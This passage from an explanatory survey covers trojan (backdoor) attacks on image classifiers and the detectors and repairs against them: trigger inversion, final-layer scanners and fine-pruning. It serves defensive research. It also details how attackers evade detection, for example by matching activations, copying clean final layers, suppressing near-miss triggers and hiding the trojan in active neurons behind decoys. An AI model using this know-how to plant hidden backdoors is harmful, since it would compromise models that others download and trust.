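Both papers assume that the attacker controls the whole training run, as a malicious training service or someone who uploads a finished model would. The input-aware attack needs this control because its generator learns alongside the classifier. Someone who can only tamper with a dataset could add warped images, including correctly labelled ones, but the WaNet results come from training the attackers ran themselves. The input-aware attacker must also run the generator on the picture that the classifier will receive, which is easy with an uploaded file but would be hard with a sticker on a road sign.

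### Stimulating one neuron at a time

ABS (artificial brain stimulation), a detector from 2019, changes the activation of one neuron at a time while the network processes clean pictures. If this sharply raises the score for one label regardless of what the pictures show, the neuron may be a trojan neuron. ABS then searches for a trigger that activates the neuron and tests that trigger on clean pictures.

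ABS does not need to compare trigger sizes across labels, but it requires a single neuron to have a large effect. Its final test also relies on one trigger working on many pictures, which the input-aware attack was designed to prevent. On CIFAR-10 networks, ABS found 18 of 20 trojans that used a fixed patch, 11 of 20 that used WaNet's warp and 3 of 20 that used input-aware triggers.

### Searching the network's features

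Those figures come from Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), whose paper *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* introduced a detector called FeatureRE. They reasoned that a trigger that works on any picture must produce some internal signal that decides the label regardless of the rest of the picture. Triggered pictures may differ widely in their pixels, but they should share this signal.

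In a simple example, a layer has only three neurons, and the network labels a picture "aeroplane" whenever the third activation is close to 8, whatever the other two are. If we plot each picture's activations as a point in three dimensions, with the third as the height, the triggered pictures all lie near a flat sheet at height 8. In a layer with more neurons, the equivalent of this sheet is called a hyperplane.

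The team looked for it in CIFAR-10 networks trojaned by six attacks, including WaNet and the input-aware attack. They selected the 3% of neurons that mattered most to each trojan and plotted their activations. Most triggered pictures had similar values and lay close to a hyperplane, while clean pictures did not. They needed the true trigger to select those neurons, so a defender has to find the hyperplane by a search:

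minimise over F and m: ℓ(B((1 − m)·A(x) + m·c), y)

subject to: ‖F(x) − x‖ ≤ τ₁, std(m·A(F(x))) ≤ τ₂, |m| ≤ τ₃

A is the part of the classifier up to the last convolutional layer, and B is the rest. F is a separate neural network that turns a clean picture x into a triggered one, so it can learn a warp, a colour filter or a patch. The mask m now selects activations instead of pixels, and c is the average of the selected activations over the pictures F altered. The search overwrites the selected activations of clean pictures with c, with the goal of making the classifier output y.

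Each of the three limits rules out a trivial solution. The first keeps the altered picture close to the original. The second limits the standard deviation of the selected activations, which keeps the altered pictures near one hyperplane. The third restricts the mask to about 5% of the activations, because overwriting all of them would produce any label in any network. FeatureRE flags a network if the recovered trojan works more than 80% of the time.

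Trojaned CIFAR-10 networks found, out of 20 for each attack, from Wang, Mei and colleagues:

| Detector | Fixed patch | Colour filter | WaNet | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| ABS | 18 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| FeatureRE | 20 | 18 | 18 | 19 |

K-Arm, like Neural Cleanse, searches for a fixed pattern of pixels. It found every trojan triggered by a patch but none triggered by a filter. FeatureRE wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean networks in each comparison, while the other two methods flagged none. In smaller tests of WaNet on digits and traffic signs, FeatureRE found 17 of 20 trojans and ABS found 12.

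FeatureRE also found 9 of 10 all-to-all trojans, which have no single target label. It searches each pair of source and target classes separately, so it doesn't need one trigger that works on every class. Wang, Mei and colleagues gave it ten clean pictures per class, and its accuracy fell significantly when it had fewer.

Nguyen and Tran found that spectral signatures could not separate WaNet's warped images from clean ones at all. Spectral signatures rely on whatever makes activations vary most, and the activations that control the label may contribute little to that variation. FeatureRE searches for these label-controlling activations, which could explain its result on WaNet.

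The recovered hyperplane can also be used to repair the model. In tests on filter, WaNet and input-aware triggers, reversing the sign of the selected activations cut the average attack success rate from 96.8% to 0.3%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

### Searching for the right representation

*UNICORN*, by Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), generalises the stamping formula:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·d)

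The function φ converts a picture into some other representation, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. The trigger only has to be a small fixed pattern in that representation. If φ leaves the picture unchanged, the formula is the same as the original. The defender doesn't know which representation the attacker used, so UNICORN trains two neural networks to approximate φ and φ⁻¹ while it searches for m and d.

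Two networks that can rewrite a picture freely could turn a frog into an aeroplane, which would fool any classifier. UNICORN therefore minimises the usual loss for the target label under four conditions:

- Converting a picture and converting it back must nearly restore the original.
- The mask may cover at most about 10% of the new representation.
- The triggered picture must score at least 0.85 on a standard measure of visual similarity to the original.
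- A small set of activations from the triggered picture must still produce the target label when the remaining activations come from a different clean picture.

The condition on activations uses the same idea as FeatureRE's hyperplane. In tests on one network design, recovered triggers worked 94% of the time with the condition and 65% without it.

The team tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with nine network designs, again using ten clean pictures per class. On average, the recovered triggers worked on 95.6% of pictures. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, the trigger Neural Cleanse recovered for a WaNet network worked on 62% of pictures, while UNICORN's worked on almost all. For an attack that reduces the number of colour shades, the figures were 56% and 99%.

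These percentages measure whether the recovered triggers work, and they are not detection rates. The difference matters because the search is so flexible. As the team notes, it can find a working transformation that has nothing to do with the attacker's trojan. A defender also needs to know how often the method finds a working transformation in a clean network.

### Separating ordinary features from the trojan's

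BTI-DBF, published in 2024, starts with the features that the network uses for its ordinary task. In the notation above, its first step is

minimise over m: ℓ(B(m·A(x)), y) − ℓ(B((1 − m)·A(x)), y)

This time y is the correct label of the clean picture x. The search looks for a mask that keeps the activations needed to classify clean pictures and leaves out those that don't help. If the network has a trojan, the trojan's features should be among those left out. BTI-DBF then trains a generator to alter pictures so that the features the mask keeps change as little as possible and the ones it leaves out change as much as possible. If the network gives most of the altered pictures the same label, that label is probably the target.

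*BAN* (2024) points out a flaw in the first step of BTI-DBF. Nothing limits the size of the mask, and the formula rewards keeping more activations, so the mask can end up keeping all of them and leaving none for the trojan. The paper corrects this in an improved version of the method. It also adds another source of evidence by perturbing the network's neurons with noise chosen to increase the loss, which can activate a trojan without any trigger in the picture.

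Other tests suggest that BTI-DBF has difficulty with triggers spread over the whole picture. *REFINE* (2025) reports that BTI-DBF recovered a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, but that its result for a blended trigger looked very different from the true one. BTI-DBF also failed on the faint checkerboard of Yang and colleagues, although they gave it 5% of the clean data. The network's predictions for the altered pictures were spread almost evenly over the classes, so no target label stood out. Yang and colleagues suggest that the checkerboard is hard to separate from ordinary content because the two overlap everywhere. Both papers propose methods that look better when BTI-DBF fails, since *REFINE* presents a rival defence and Yang and colleagues present an attack.

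### Reading the final layer

A defender can check whether a network has a trojan without searching for a trigger. Two detectors published in May 2026 by overlapping teams examine the network's last layers instead, which takes milliseconds.

In most classifiers, the last layer computes a score for each class i:

zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ

Here h is the list of activations from the previous layer, and wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and bias for that class. A trigger changes h to h + δ. For the trojan to work, the target class t must then score higher than every other class j:

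(wₜ − wⱼ)·h + (wₜ − wⱼ)·δ + (bₜ − bⱼ) > 0

When a frog image contains the trigger and j is "frog", the first term is usually negative because the image still has the features of a frog. The other two terms have to outweigh it. Training can make them do so by enlarging the target class's weights, aligning those weights with δ or raising the target class's bias, all of which leave traces in the final layer. Training can also make δ larger by changing earlier layers, which may leave no traces in the final layer.

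An earlier detector, DQ, checks only whether one class has an unusually high average weight. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, found that the trace a trojan leaves varies with the network and the attack. In one network with a blended trigger, for example, the target class had an ordinary average weight but the highest bias of any class. Their detector, DFBScanner, can use up to 62 statistics of the final layer's weights and biases, and selects a useful subset for each combination of dataset and network design. It combines these into one score per class and compares the list of scores with the average list for clean networks. If the two differ too much, it flags the network and names the class with the highest score as the target.

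DFBScanner detected 97.2% of 4,320 trojaned networks and wrongly flagged 4.2% of 382 clean ones, taking about one millisecond per network on an ordinary processor. The 0.95% false-alarm rate in the paper's summary comes from a smaller test with 210 clean networks. On CIFAR-10, DFBScanner detected every trojaned ResNet-18 but only 66% of trojans in a small convolutional network.

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes HTell, which tests how a network's last layers behave instead of reading their weights. HTell feeds these layers lists of random numbers in place of activations from real pictures. If a trojan has enlarged the region of inputs assigned to the target class, random inputs should fall into that region unusually often. HTell averages each class's probability over the random inputs and raises an alarm if any average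 is too high. For one set of ten-class networks, where an even split would give each class an average of 0.1, the team set the alarm threshold at 0.179.

In the main test, HTell found 99.0% of 4,850 trojaned networks and wrongly flagged 2.1% of 426 clean ones, in about 13 milliseconds each on a graphics processor. An all-to-all trojan makes every class a target, so no single class stands out. For these trojans, another version of HTell compares the whole list of averages with that of clean networks. It found 693 of 700 trojaned networks and wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean ones, but it cannot identify the target classes.

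### Clean pictures, reference models and time

Both fast detectors are called "data-free" because they need no pictures, but their designers trained other networks to choose the settings. HTell used 85 clean and 485 trojaned networks, and DFBScanner used 160 clean and 864 trojaned ones. The settings depend on the network design. In one design, HTell found 97% of trojans when the random numbers followed a normal distribution, but 63% when they followed a uniform one. A defender with an unfamiliar design would have to train new reference networks first, which could take far longer than the scan.

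The reference networks also resemble the test networks, since the teams made both with largely the same attacks and software. This could inflate the results, although DFBScanner did nearly as well when its reference set included only half of the attacks, finding 88% to 100% of the trojans, depending on the dataset. DFBScanner can also work without reference networks if the defender has a large collection of similar, mostly clean models, because it can look for models whose scores differ from the rest.

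FeatureRE and the other inversion methods need no reference networks but take much longer. In the HTell team's tests, FeatureRE took about six minutes on a CIFAR-10 network and 14 hours on one with 200 classes. Neural Cleanse took about as long on CIFAR-10 and more than 24 hours with 200 classes.

FeatureRE also did much worse in those tests than in its designers' own. It found 44% of the trojaned networks and wrongly flagged 12% of the clean ones, whereas its designers had reported finding 92 of 100 trojaned networks in their main comparison. The newer tests covered more attacks and network designs, and the designers of a competing method ran them, so it is hard to know how much of the drop reflects a weakness in FeatureRE.

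| Detector | Clean pictures | Reference networks | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Yes | No | One small pattern of pixels works on every picture |
| ABS | Yes | No | One neuron can strongly raise the target's score |
| FeatureRE | Yes | No | Triggered pictures share the values of a few activations |
| UNICORN | Yes | No | The trigger is a small pattern in some representation |
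| BTI-DBF | Yes | No | Ordinary and trojan features are separable |
| DFBScanner | No | Yes | The trojan leaves traces in the final layer's weights |
| HTell | No | Yes | The target class attracts random inputs to the last layers |

Newer detectors make weaker assumptions about the trigger than earlier ones did. FeatureRE requires triggered pictures to share activations rather than pixels. UNICORN allows the trigger to change every pixel, as long as the trigger is small in some other representation. DFBScanner and HTell assume only that the trojan has affected the last layers, regardless of what the trigger looks like. An attacker can violate that assumption by copying those layers from a clean network and training only the earlier ones.

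## Can an attacker design a trojan to evade detection?

An attacker who knows how a detector works can often hide a trojan from it. The detector HTell, for example, feeds random numbers into a network's last layers. Its designers, Yu and colleagues, trained 280 trojaned networks whose last layers came unchanged from clean networks. HTell detected only 10.7% of these networks on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on German traffic signs, compared with 97% and 99% for ordinary trojans. The attack reduced accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point and did not lower the attack success rate.

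The defender can respond by feeding in the random numbers one block of layers earlier. That raised the detection rates to 92.1% and 89.3%, although Yu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this version. An attacker who expected this defense could copy the earlier block from the clean network too, but would then have fewer layers left to hold the trojan.

Attacks designed with a particular defence in mind are called adaptive. Most of those below need control of the whole training run.

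### Making triggered and clean images look alike inside the network

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, gave an early demonstration that an attacker can train a trojan to evade detection. Several defences at the time relied on triggered and clean images producing different activations. Tan and Shokri trained a classifier alongside a second network that learned to distinguish the two kinds of image from the activations in a late layer. They penalised the classifier whenever the second network succeeded. After training, a triggered image could produce activations in that layer similar to those of a clean image of the target class, so the classifier still gave it the target label.

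The experiments used two network designs on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, with a white square added to 5% of the training images. The ranges below cover all four combinations of network and dataset.

| Measurement | Ordinary trojan | Adaptive trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images left after spectral signatures | 1–2% | 47–69% |
| Attack success after spectral signatures and retraining | 0–1.5% | 90–97% |
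| Attack success after activation clustering and retraining | 0–2% | 74–96% |

The test put these two defences at a disadvantage by making them use activations from the attacker's network. A defender would normally train a new network on the suspect data, without the attacker's penalty, and the "ordinary trojan" column shows how well screening would work in that case. The results matter more to a defender who has only the finished model, because they show that its activations can be misleading if the attacker controlled the training. Qi and colleagues later achieved something similar by changing only the data.

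Tan and Shokri also attacked the pruning step of Neural Cleanse, which removes the neurons whose average activation changes most when the trigger is present. They made the trojan neurons' activations very small, so the change was small too. In a traffic-sign network, pruning removed the ordinary trojan but lowered accuracy by about 8%. When the trojan was designed to evade pruning, the defence removed ordinary neurons first, so accuracy fell sharply while the attack success rate rose. They gave the defence the true trigger, so this experiment does not show whether Neural Cleanse could still have found the trigger itself.

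### Trojaned networks that resemble clean ones

A more general approach is to make the whole network resemble a clean one. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest built around such "evasive trojans". The organisers added trojans to clean networks while keeping the networks similar to clean ones, and trained them to ignore patterns other than the exact trigger. This approach also requires the attacker to control the training run.

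The contest scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random trojaned network a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. On networks for handwritten digits, the best of three existing detectors scored 94.1% against ordinary trojans and 73.9% against the organisers' evasive ones. Contestants then tried to build trojans that were even harder to detect, and the winning entry lowered the best detector's score to 49.3%.

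That last figure somewhat overstates the attackers' success. Two of the three detectors used fixed rules, and the scoring rewarded contestants for pushing those detectors' scores below 50%. A defender could then do better than chance by reversing the detectors' answers. Mazeika and colleagues write that, even after allowing for this, the winning entries were still harder to detect than the organisers' trojans. The third detector, MNTD, is a classifier that learns from examples of clean and trojaned networks. It did no better than chance on the winning entries, even though it had trained on the contestants' own trojans.

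In other parts of the contest, contestants instead had to detect evasive trojans, name their target labels and locate their triggers. The networks in these parts classified digits, traffic signs and two sets of photographs.

| Task | Neural Cleanse | ABS | MNTD | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the trojan (AUROC) | 73.7% | 62.9% | 63.4% | 99.98% |
| Name the target label (accuracy) | 55.7% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 98.6% |
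| Locate the trigger (overlap) | 6.6% | – | 5.5% | 28.4% |

Existing methods therefore had difficulty recovering the target label and the trigger. Neural Cleanse had identified the correct target in all six of its designers' trojaned networks, but it did so in little more than half of the contest's evasive networks. The contest did not test target and trigger recovery on ordinary trojans, so we can't tell from its results how much of the difficulty came from the evasive training.

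New methods almost always recovered the target label but were much worse at recovering the trigger. Overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true patches, divided by the total area they together cover. Two patches of equal size that share about 44% of their area would score 28.4%.

### Triggers with no near misses

Two attacks from 2024 interfere more directly with trigger inversion, which relies on finding patterns that partly work and improving them. For example, if the search tries a half-transparent yellow square on an ordinary trojaned network, the probability of "speed limit" may rise a little. The optimiser can then calculate which pixel changes would raise it further, and it follows this slope, or gradient, until it reaches a pattern that works.

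Gradient shaping (GRASP) removes much of the slope that gradient-based inversion follows to find a trigger. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, describe it as shrinking the trigger's effective radius, which is how far a pattern can be from the true trigger and still set off the trojan. Outside that radius, there is little slope to guide the search. They write that this makes inversion harder without substantially weakening the trojan.

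BELT suppresses "fuzzy" versions of the trigger, so that the exact pattern still works but similar ones are less likely to. This undermines the assumption that a defender needs only an approximate trigger, such as the partial ones Neural Cleanse often recovers. If the trigger is a square and the network responds only to the whole square, the smallest working pattern should be about as large as the square, and the target label may no longer stand out.

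Training the network to ignore near misses, patterns that resemble the trigger but don't match it exactly, can be a very effective way to evade detection. Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack escaped Neural Cleanse only after they trained the network to ignore triggers made for other pictures. But this tactic probably makes a trojan less reliable on a real road sign, because a sticker photographed at an angle or in poor light is also a near miss.

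Hwang and Seok also proved that a trigger's success rate does not determine how hard it is to find a working one. They built two families of models for a defender who can only submit pictures and read the predicted labels. The defender knows every model in the family but not which one is being tested, and each model has a single working trigger. The two families match in which trigger works on which model and in how often each query returns each label across the family. With 48 possible models, the defender needs at most 5 queries in one family and up to 15 in the other. The families differ in which models return which wrong labels, and wrong labels can help the defender rule models out. The setting is artificial, but they reproduced the result with trained CIFAR-10 networks.

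### Using fewer poisoned images

An attacker who controls only the training data can make a trojan harder to detect by poisoning fewer images. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* tested this in December 2025. The paper looked for the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still succeeded about 90% of the time. A BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 99.9% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 50 images.

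Older detectors did much worse on these networks than in their own papers. UNICORN had detected 95% of BadNets trojans at a 5% poisoning rate, but in the new tests it detected 54% at 0.1%. BTI-DBF fell from 100% to 72%. The lower poisoning rate may not explain the whole drop, because neither detector worked properly on clean networks either. UNICORN wrongly flagged 48% of them, and BTI-DBF, at the setting that gave 72%, flagged them all.

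The paper's tests of MM-BD, a 2024 detector, allow a fairer comparison because the same team ran them at different poisoning rates. For each class, MM-BD searches for an input that maximises that class's lead over every other class, and it raises an alarm if one class's lead is unusually large. When the team raised the poisoning rate from 5% to 10%, MM-BD's detection rate rose from 90% to 98% for WaNet's warp and from 30% to 78% for Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. For an attack that reduces the number of colour shades, detection rose from zero to 66% when the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 10%.

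Yu and colleagues also varied the rate, using patch triggers and 48 trojaned networks at each setting. HTell found all 48 at a 10% rate and 43 at 1%. DQ, which reads only the average weights of the last layer, found 43 at 10% and 32 at 1%. BARBIE, which examines the later layers, did better at the lower rate, finding 24 at 10% and 29 at 1%. A lower rate therefore usually helps the attacker, but not against every detector.

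The December 2025 paper describes another attack that needs only poisoned data. The attacker adds the trigger to some images from one class, such as stop signs, and gives them the target label, then adds it to images from other classes but keeps their correct labels. The trojan then affects mainly stop signs, so a search for a pattern that works on every class is less likely to find it. On CIFAR-10 networks with a BadNets patch, adding the correctly labelled images cut detection by Neural Cleanse from 94% to 48% and by MM-BD from 66% to 40%, while the attack success rate stayed at 92%.

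### Searching away from a class's ordinary features

The same team proposed class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) to detect weaker trojans. MM-BD can miss a trojan because a clean class may also have a large lead if its ordinary features are very distinctive. In the target class, the lead comes partly from ordinary features and partly from the trigger. CSO suppresses each class's ordinary features during the search, so a large lead is more likely to come from a trigger.

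Suppose a classifier uses three features: green skin, wings and the trigger. Its weights for "frog" are 10, 0 and 0, and its weights for "aeroplane", the target, are 0, 6 and 3. The highest possible score for an input of length 1 is 10 for "frog" and about 6.7 for "aeroplane", so the target does not stand out. If the search excludes green skin for "frog" and wings for "aeroplane", the highest scores become 0 and 3, and only the target still has a positive score. The team proved that this holds in general for linear classifiers in which each clean class's weights are a combination of its own training images.

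For a neural network, CSO first uses about ten clean pictures per class to find the activations that the network relies on to recognise that class. It then adds a penalty to an existing detector's search. With MM-BD, the search for class t becomes

minimise over z: −[gₜ(z) − max gₖ(z)] + λ·Cₜ(z)

Here z is the input, gₜ(z) is its score for class t, and the maximum is over all other classes k. Cₜ(z) measures how closely the activations for z resemble the ordinary features of class t, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

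Detection at low poisoning rates on CIFAR-10, from *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*:

| Detector | Clean networks wrongly flagged | BadNets patch | WaNet | Input-aware | Clean-label (Turner and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 28% | 90% | 26% | 44% | 0% |
| Neural Cleanse with CSO | 30% | 100% | 54% | 74% | 4% |
| MM-BD | 14% | 82% | 90% | 76% | 30% |
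| MM-BD with CSO | 4% | 92% | 88% | 84% | 76% |

A detection counted only if the method also identified the right target. CSO improved most of the results, and with MM-BD it also reduced false alarms. But each figure comes from only ten networks, with five runs on each, so small differences mean little. The combined method still found only 36% of trojans on CIFAR-10 that used the colour-shade trigger and 36% of input-aware trojans on traffic signs.

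CSO assumes that the trigger's features differ from the target class's ordinary features, so the team tried to defeat it with a trigger made from those ordinary features. They made "dog" the target class and blended pieces of a dog's face into the poisoned images. MM-BD with CSO detected every trojan when the face was at 50% strength, and 90% of trojans at 80% strength, where the dog was plainly visible. It also detected 98% of the blended attacks that Qi and colleagues had designed to keep poisoned and clean images from separating.

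In both tests the attacker controlled only the data. Tan and Shokri's attack, in which the attacker controls the whole training run, was much harder to detect. It makes activations for triggered pictures resemble those for clean ones, which directly violates CSO's assumption. MM-BD detected none of these trojans, and MM-BD with CSO detected 40%.

### Detectors the attacker did not plan for

MM-BD did not exist when Tan and Shokri designed their attack, so evasion can carry over to a detector that the attacker has never seen. The same happened in the final round of the Trojan Detection Challenge, which used 1,000 digit networks, half of them trojaned with a winning evasion team's method. The organisers had scored that method against MNTD and the two detectors with fixed rules, but it also worked against Neural Cleanse and ABS. They scored 60.3% and 49.0%, both lower than their scores against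 the organisers' own evasive trojans.

Yet new detectors found the same trojans easily. Two teams scored 100% in the final round and a third scored 99.7%. One of the teams that scored 100% used a classifier that takes the network's weights as input. In the main detection task, the winning team trained a basic model on simple summary statistics of each layer's weights, which worked well for three of the four datasets. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a trojan which evades existing detectors may still be vulnerable to new ones, and that it may be hard to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights.

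A defender would find these results hard to reproduce. The contestants in the detection task had about a thousand labelled networks to learn from, including trojans made the same way as those in the test, while someone checking a single downloaded model has no such examples. The contest is good evidence that these evasive trojans left traces, but much weaker evidence that a defender could find the traces of an unfamiliar attack.

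HTell's designers came closer to that situation when they tested it on attacks intended to evade earlier methods. One was LOTUS, which divides images into groups and gives each group its own trigger. Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2024) argue in *LOTUS* that attacks are easy to detect mainly because they use one trigger for every input. The tests also included Qi and colleagues' patch attack and DRUPE, which plants the trojan in a network that other people use to extract features and makes the network's activations for triggered and clean images similar.

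Trojaned networks found, from Yu and colleagues:

| Detector | LOTUS | Qi and colleagues' patches | DRUPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | 0 of 44 | 5 of 44 | 4 of 60 |
| DQ | 6 of 44 | 43 of 44 | 3 of 60 |
| HTell | 43 of 44 | 44 of 44 | 60 of 60 |

HTell wrongly flagged 3 of the 88 clean networks in the first two tests and none of the 60 in the third. But none of the attacks in these tests was aimed at HTell, and the attack that was aimed at it reduced its detection rate to between 5% and 11%. An attacker therefore gains a large advantage by correctly guessing which defence will be used.

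A defender can make the attacker's guessing harder by running several tests that look for different things. DQ and MM-BD would be a poor pair against LOTUS, since both missed nearly all of its trojans. HTell and a trigger-inversion method might do better, because copying the last layers from a clean network does not obviously stop the defender from finding a trigger in the pixels. But each extra test adds false alarms. If two tests each wrongly flag 4% of clean networks and their errors are independent, together they flag nearly 8%. The contest also shows that one trojan can fool several detectors at once.

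Whether a trojan evades detection also depends on who acts last. In *Game of Trojans*, Sahabandu (2024) criticises output-based detectors for assuming that the attacker neither knows about them nor adapts. The paper analyses a contest in which both sides keep retraining. An attacker who offers a model for download can try every published detector before uploading it but cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded. A defender can retest those copies whenever a better detector appears, although by then the model may have been in use for years.

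## How does pruning neurons remove a trojan?

A defender who finds a trojan in a model can discard the model, but may have no replacement. Wang and colleagues point out that someone with only the finished network and some test images cannot retrain it from scratch. That defender has to repair the network. Pruning repairs a network by disabling chosen neurons, usually by setting their outputs or weights to zero. It can work because many trojaned networks contain trojan neurons, which respond mainly to the trigger.

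If the defender had the trigger, choosing the neurons would be simple. For each neuron, the defender could calculate

change = average over clean images of (activation with the trigger − activation without it)

and prune the neurons with the largest change. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, treat this quantity as the ideal measure of how much a neuron contributes to a trojan. Defenders seldom have the trigger, so pruning methods rank neurons by something else. According to Iwahana and colleagues, these substitutes often agree poorly with the ideal measure.

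### Pruning the least active neurons

Liu and colleagues reasoned that a neuron that stays inactive on clean images is either unused or used only for the trigger, so the network can lose it without harm. The defender runs clean images through the network and records each neuron's average activation, then prunes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and checks accuracy on clean images after each step. In their tests, Liu and colleagues stopped pruning once accuracy had fallen by more than 4%.

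Suppose a layer has four neurons, and the second carries the trojan.

| Neuron | Mean activation on clean images | Mean activation with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The defender can measure only the middle column. Pruning neuron 1 changes nothing, because no image activates it. Pruning neuron 2 disables the trojan and barely affects clean images. Pruning neuron 3 removes a feature the network needs, so accuracy falls and the defender stops pruning.

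Liu and colleagues saw roughly three phases when they pruned real networks. The first neurons pruned respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changes neither accuracy nor the attack success rate. The next ones respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so the attack success rate falls while accuracy holds. In the last phase, pruning reaches neurons that clean inputs activate, and accuracy starts to fall.

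Liu and colleagues tested the method on three trojaned networks. One recognised 1,283 faces, with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger. Another recognised spoken digits, and a noise pattern made it report each digit as the next one up. The third classified traffic signs, with a Post-it note as the trigger. Its training data gave triggered signs random wrong labels, so this trojan had no target label. For that network, they define attack success as the share of clean accuracy that the trigger removes.

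They pruned only the last convolutional layer. Attack success dropped sharply once they had removed between 68% and 82% of its neurons, while accuracy was still close to its original level. With the 4% stopping rule, attack success fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

A defender cannot see the sharp drop in attack success, because measuring it requires the trigger, which the defender does not have. The defender can only keep pruning until accuracy falls, assuming that the trojan neurons were pruned first.

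### Putting the trojan on active neurons

An attacker who controls the training can make that assumption false. Liu and colleagues designed a "pruning-aware" attack with four steps:

1. Train the network on clean data.
2. Prune the neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, as the defender would.
3. Train the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the remaining neurons have to learn both the ordinary task and the trojan. If they can't, put a neuron back and try again.
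4. Put all the pruned neurons back with their original weights, but lower their biases so that they stay inactive.

The last step restores the design that the user asked for, and the restored neurons act as decoys.

In the toy example, the attacker would prune neurons 1 and 2, train the trojan into neurons 3 and 4, and then restore the first two. Suppose neuron 4 still has a mean activation of 1.2 on clean images, but the trigger raises it to 6, which later layers can use to choose the target label. The defender prunes neurons 1 and 2, which are now both inactive decoys, and this affects neither accuracy nor the trojan. Pruning neuron 3 lowers accuracy, so the defender stops, leaving the trojan intact in neuron 4, the most active neuron in the layer.

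This is one way a single neuron can have two functions. Liu and colleagues also suggest that a trojan could work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs normally activate.

Their attack worked on all three networks. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were inactive on both clean and triggered images, and both kinds activated the same remaining neurons. By the time pruning reduced the attack success rate, accuracy on clean faces had fallen below 23%. In the speech network, cutting attack success to 13% now lowered accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. In the traffic-sign network, pruning lowered accuracy while attack success stayed high.

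Clean-label poisoning may put a trojan on active neurons even when the attacker does not design it to. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested a clean-label attack on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. Pruning the least active neurons until accuracy fell by four points left the attack success rate unchanged in three of the tests and lowered it by at most 28 points in the others. The paper attributes this to the network learning the trigger with neurons it already uses for ordinary inputs.

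### Fine-pruning

Liu and colleagues responded to the pruning-aware attack by pruning the network and then fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on clean data. They call the combination fine-pruning.

Pruning and fine-tuning are each meant to cover a weakness in the other. If a neuron outputs zero on every clean image, a small change to its weights doesn't affect the loss on those images. Fine-tuning alone should therefore leave those weights unchanged and an ordinary trojan in place, but pruning removes it. In the pruning-aware attack, pruning removes only decoy neurons, but the trojan shares its neurons with the ordinary task, so fine-tuning on clean images changes their weights.

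Clean accuracy and attack success rate in Liu and colleagues:

| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 97.8% / 100% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 97.4% / 99.8% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.7% / 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 99.0% / 77.0% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.8% / 2.0% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 98.8% / 78.0% | 98.8% / 52.0% | 98.6% / 0% |
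| Traffic signs, ordinary | 84.9% / 99.1% | 85.7% / 92.1% | 87.3% / 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 82.0% / 89.9% | 87.2% / 41.9% | 87.4% / 36.6% |

Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning against every attack, and it never lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. It almost eliminated the face and speech trojans, but the traffic-sign trojan partly survived. The attack success rate of 36.6%, as defined for that network, means that the trigger still reduced accuracy from about 87% to about 55%. Liu and colleagues note that this attack is harder to stop because any wrong answer counts as a success.

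The results are better evidence that the method works than that the explanation is correct. Fine-tuning completely removed the ordinary face trojan, which it would not have done if it could not affect trojan neurons. On speech, fine-tuning did slightly worse against the pruning-aware attack than against the ordinary one, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Perhaps some trojan neurons were weakly active on clean inputs, like neuron 2 in the toy example, or fine-tuning weakened the trojan by changing other parts of the network.

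Fine-tuning took a few minutes, whereas training a large network from scratch can take days. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the repair always works, since an attacker might find weights from which further training on clean data would not remove the trojan. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, because enough noise would erase the trojan along with everything else the network has learned.

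Other teams have had less success with fine-pruning. Wang and colleagues found that it quickly lowered accuracy in their own traffic-sign network, which has 43 classes instead of three.

### Pruning with a recovered trigger

A defender who has recovered a trigger with Neural Cleanse can use it to better identify which neurons to prune. Wang and colleagues stamp the recovered trigger on clean images, calculate how much it raises each neuron's activation, and prune the neurons with the largest increase first. They stop when the network no longer responds to the recovered trigger.

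In the traffic-sign network, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer cut the attack success rate to nearly zero and lowered accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. This is a surprisingly large share, because the top 1% of neurons in that layer had been enough on their own to keep the trojan working. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy, since weaker trojan neurons can still produce the target label after the defender removes the strongest ones.

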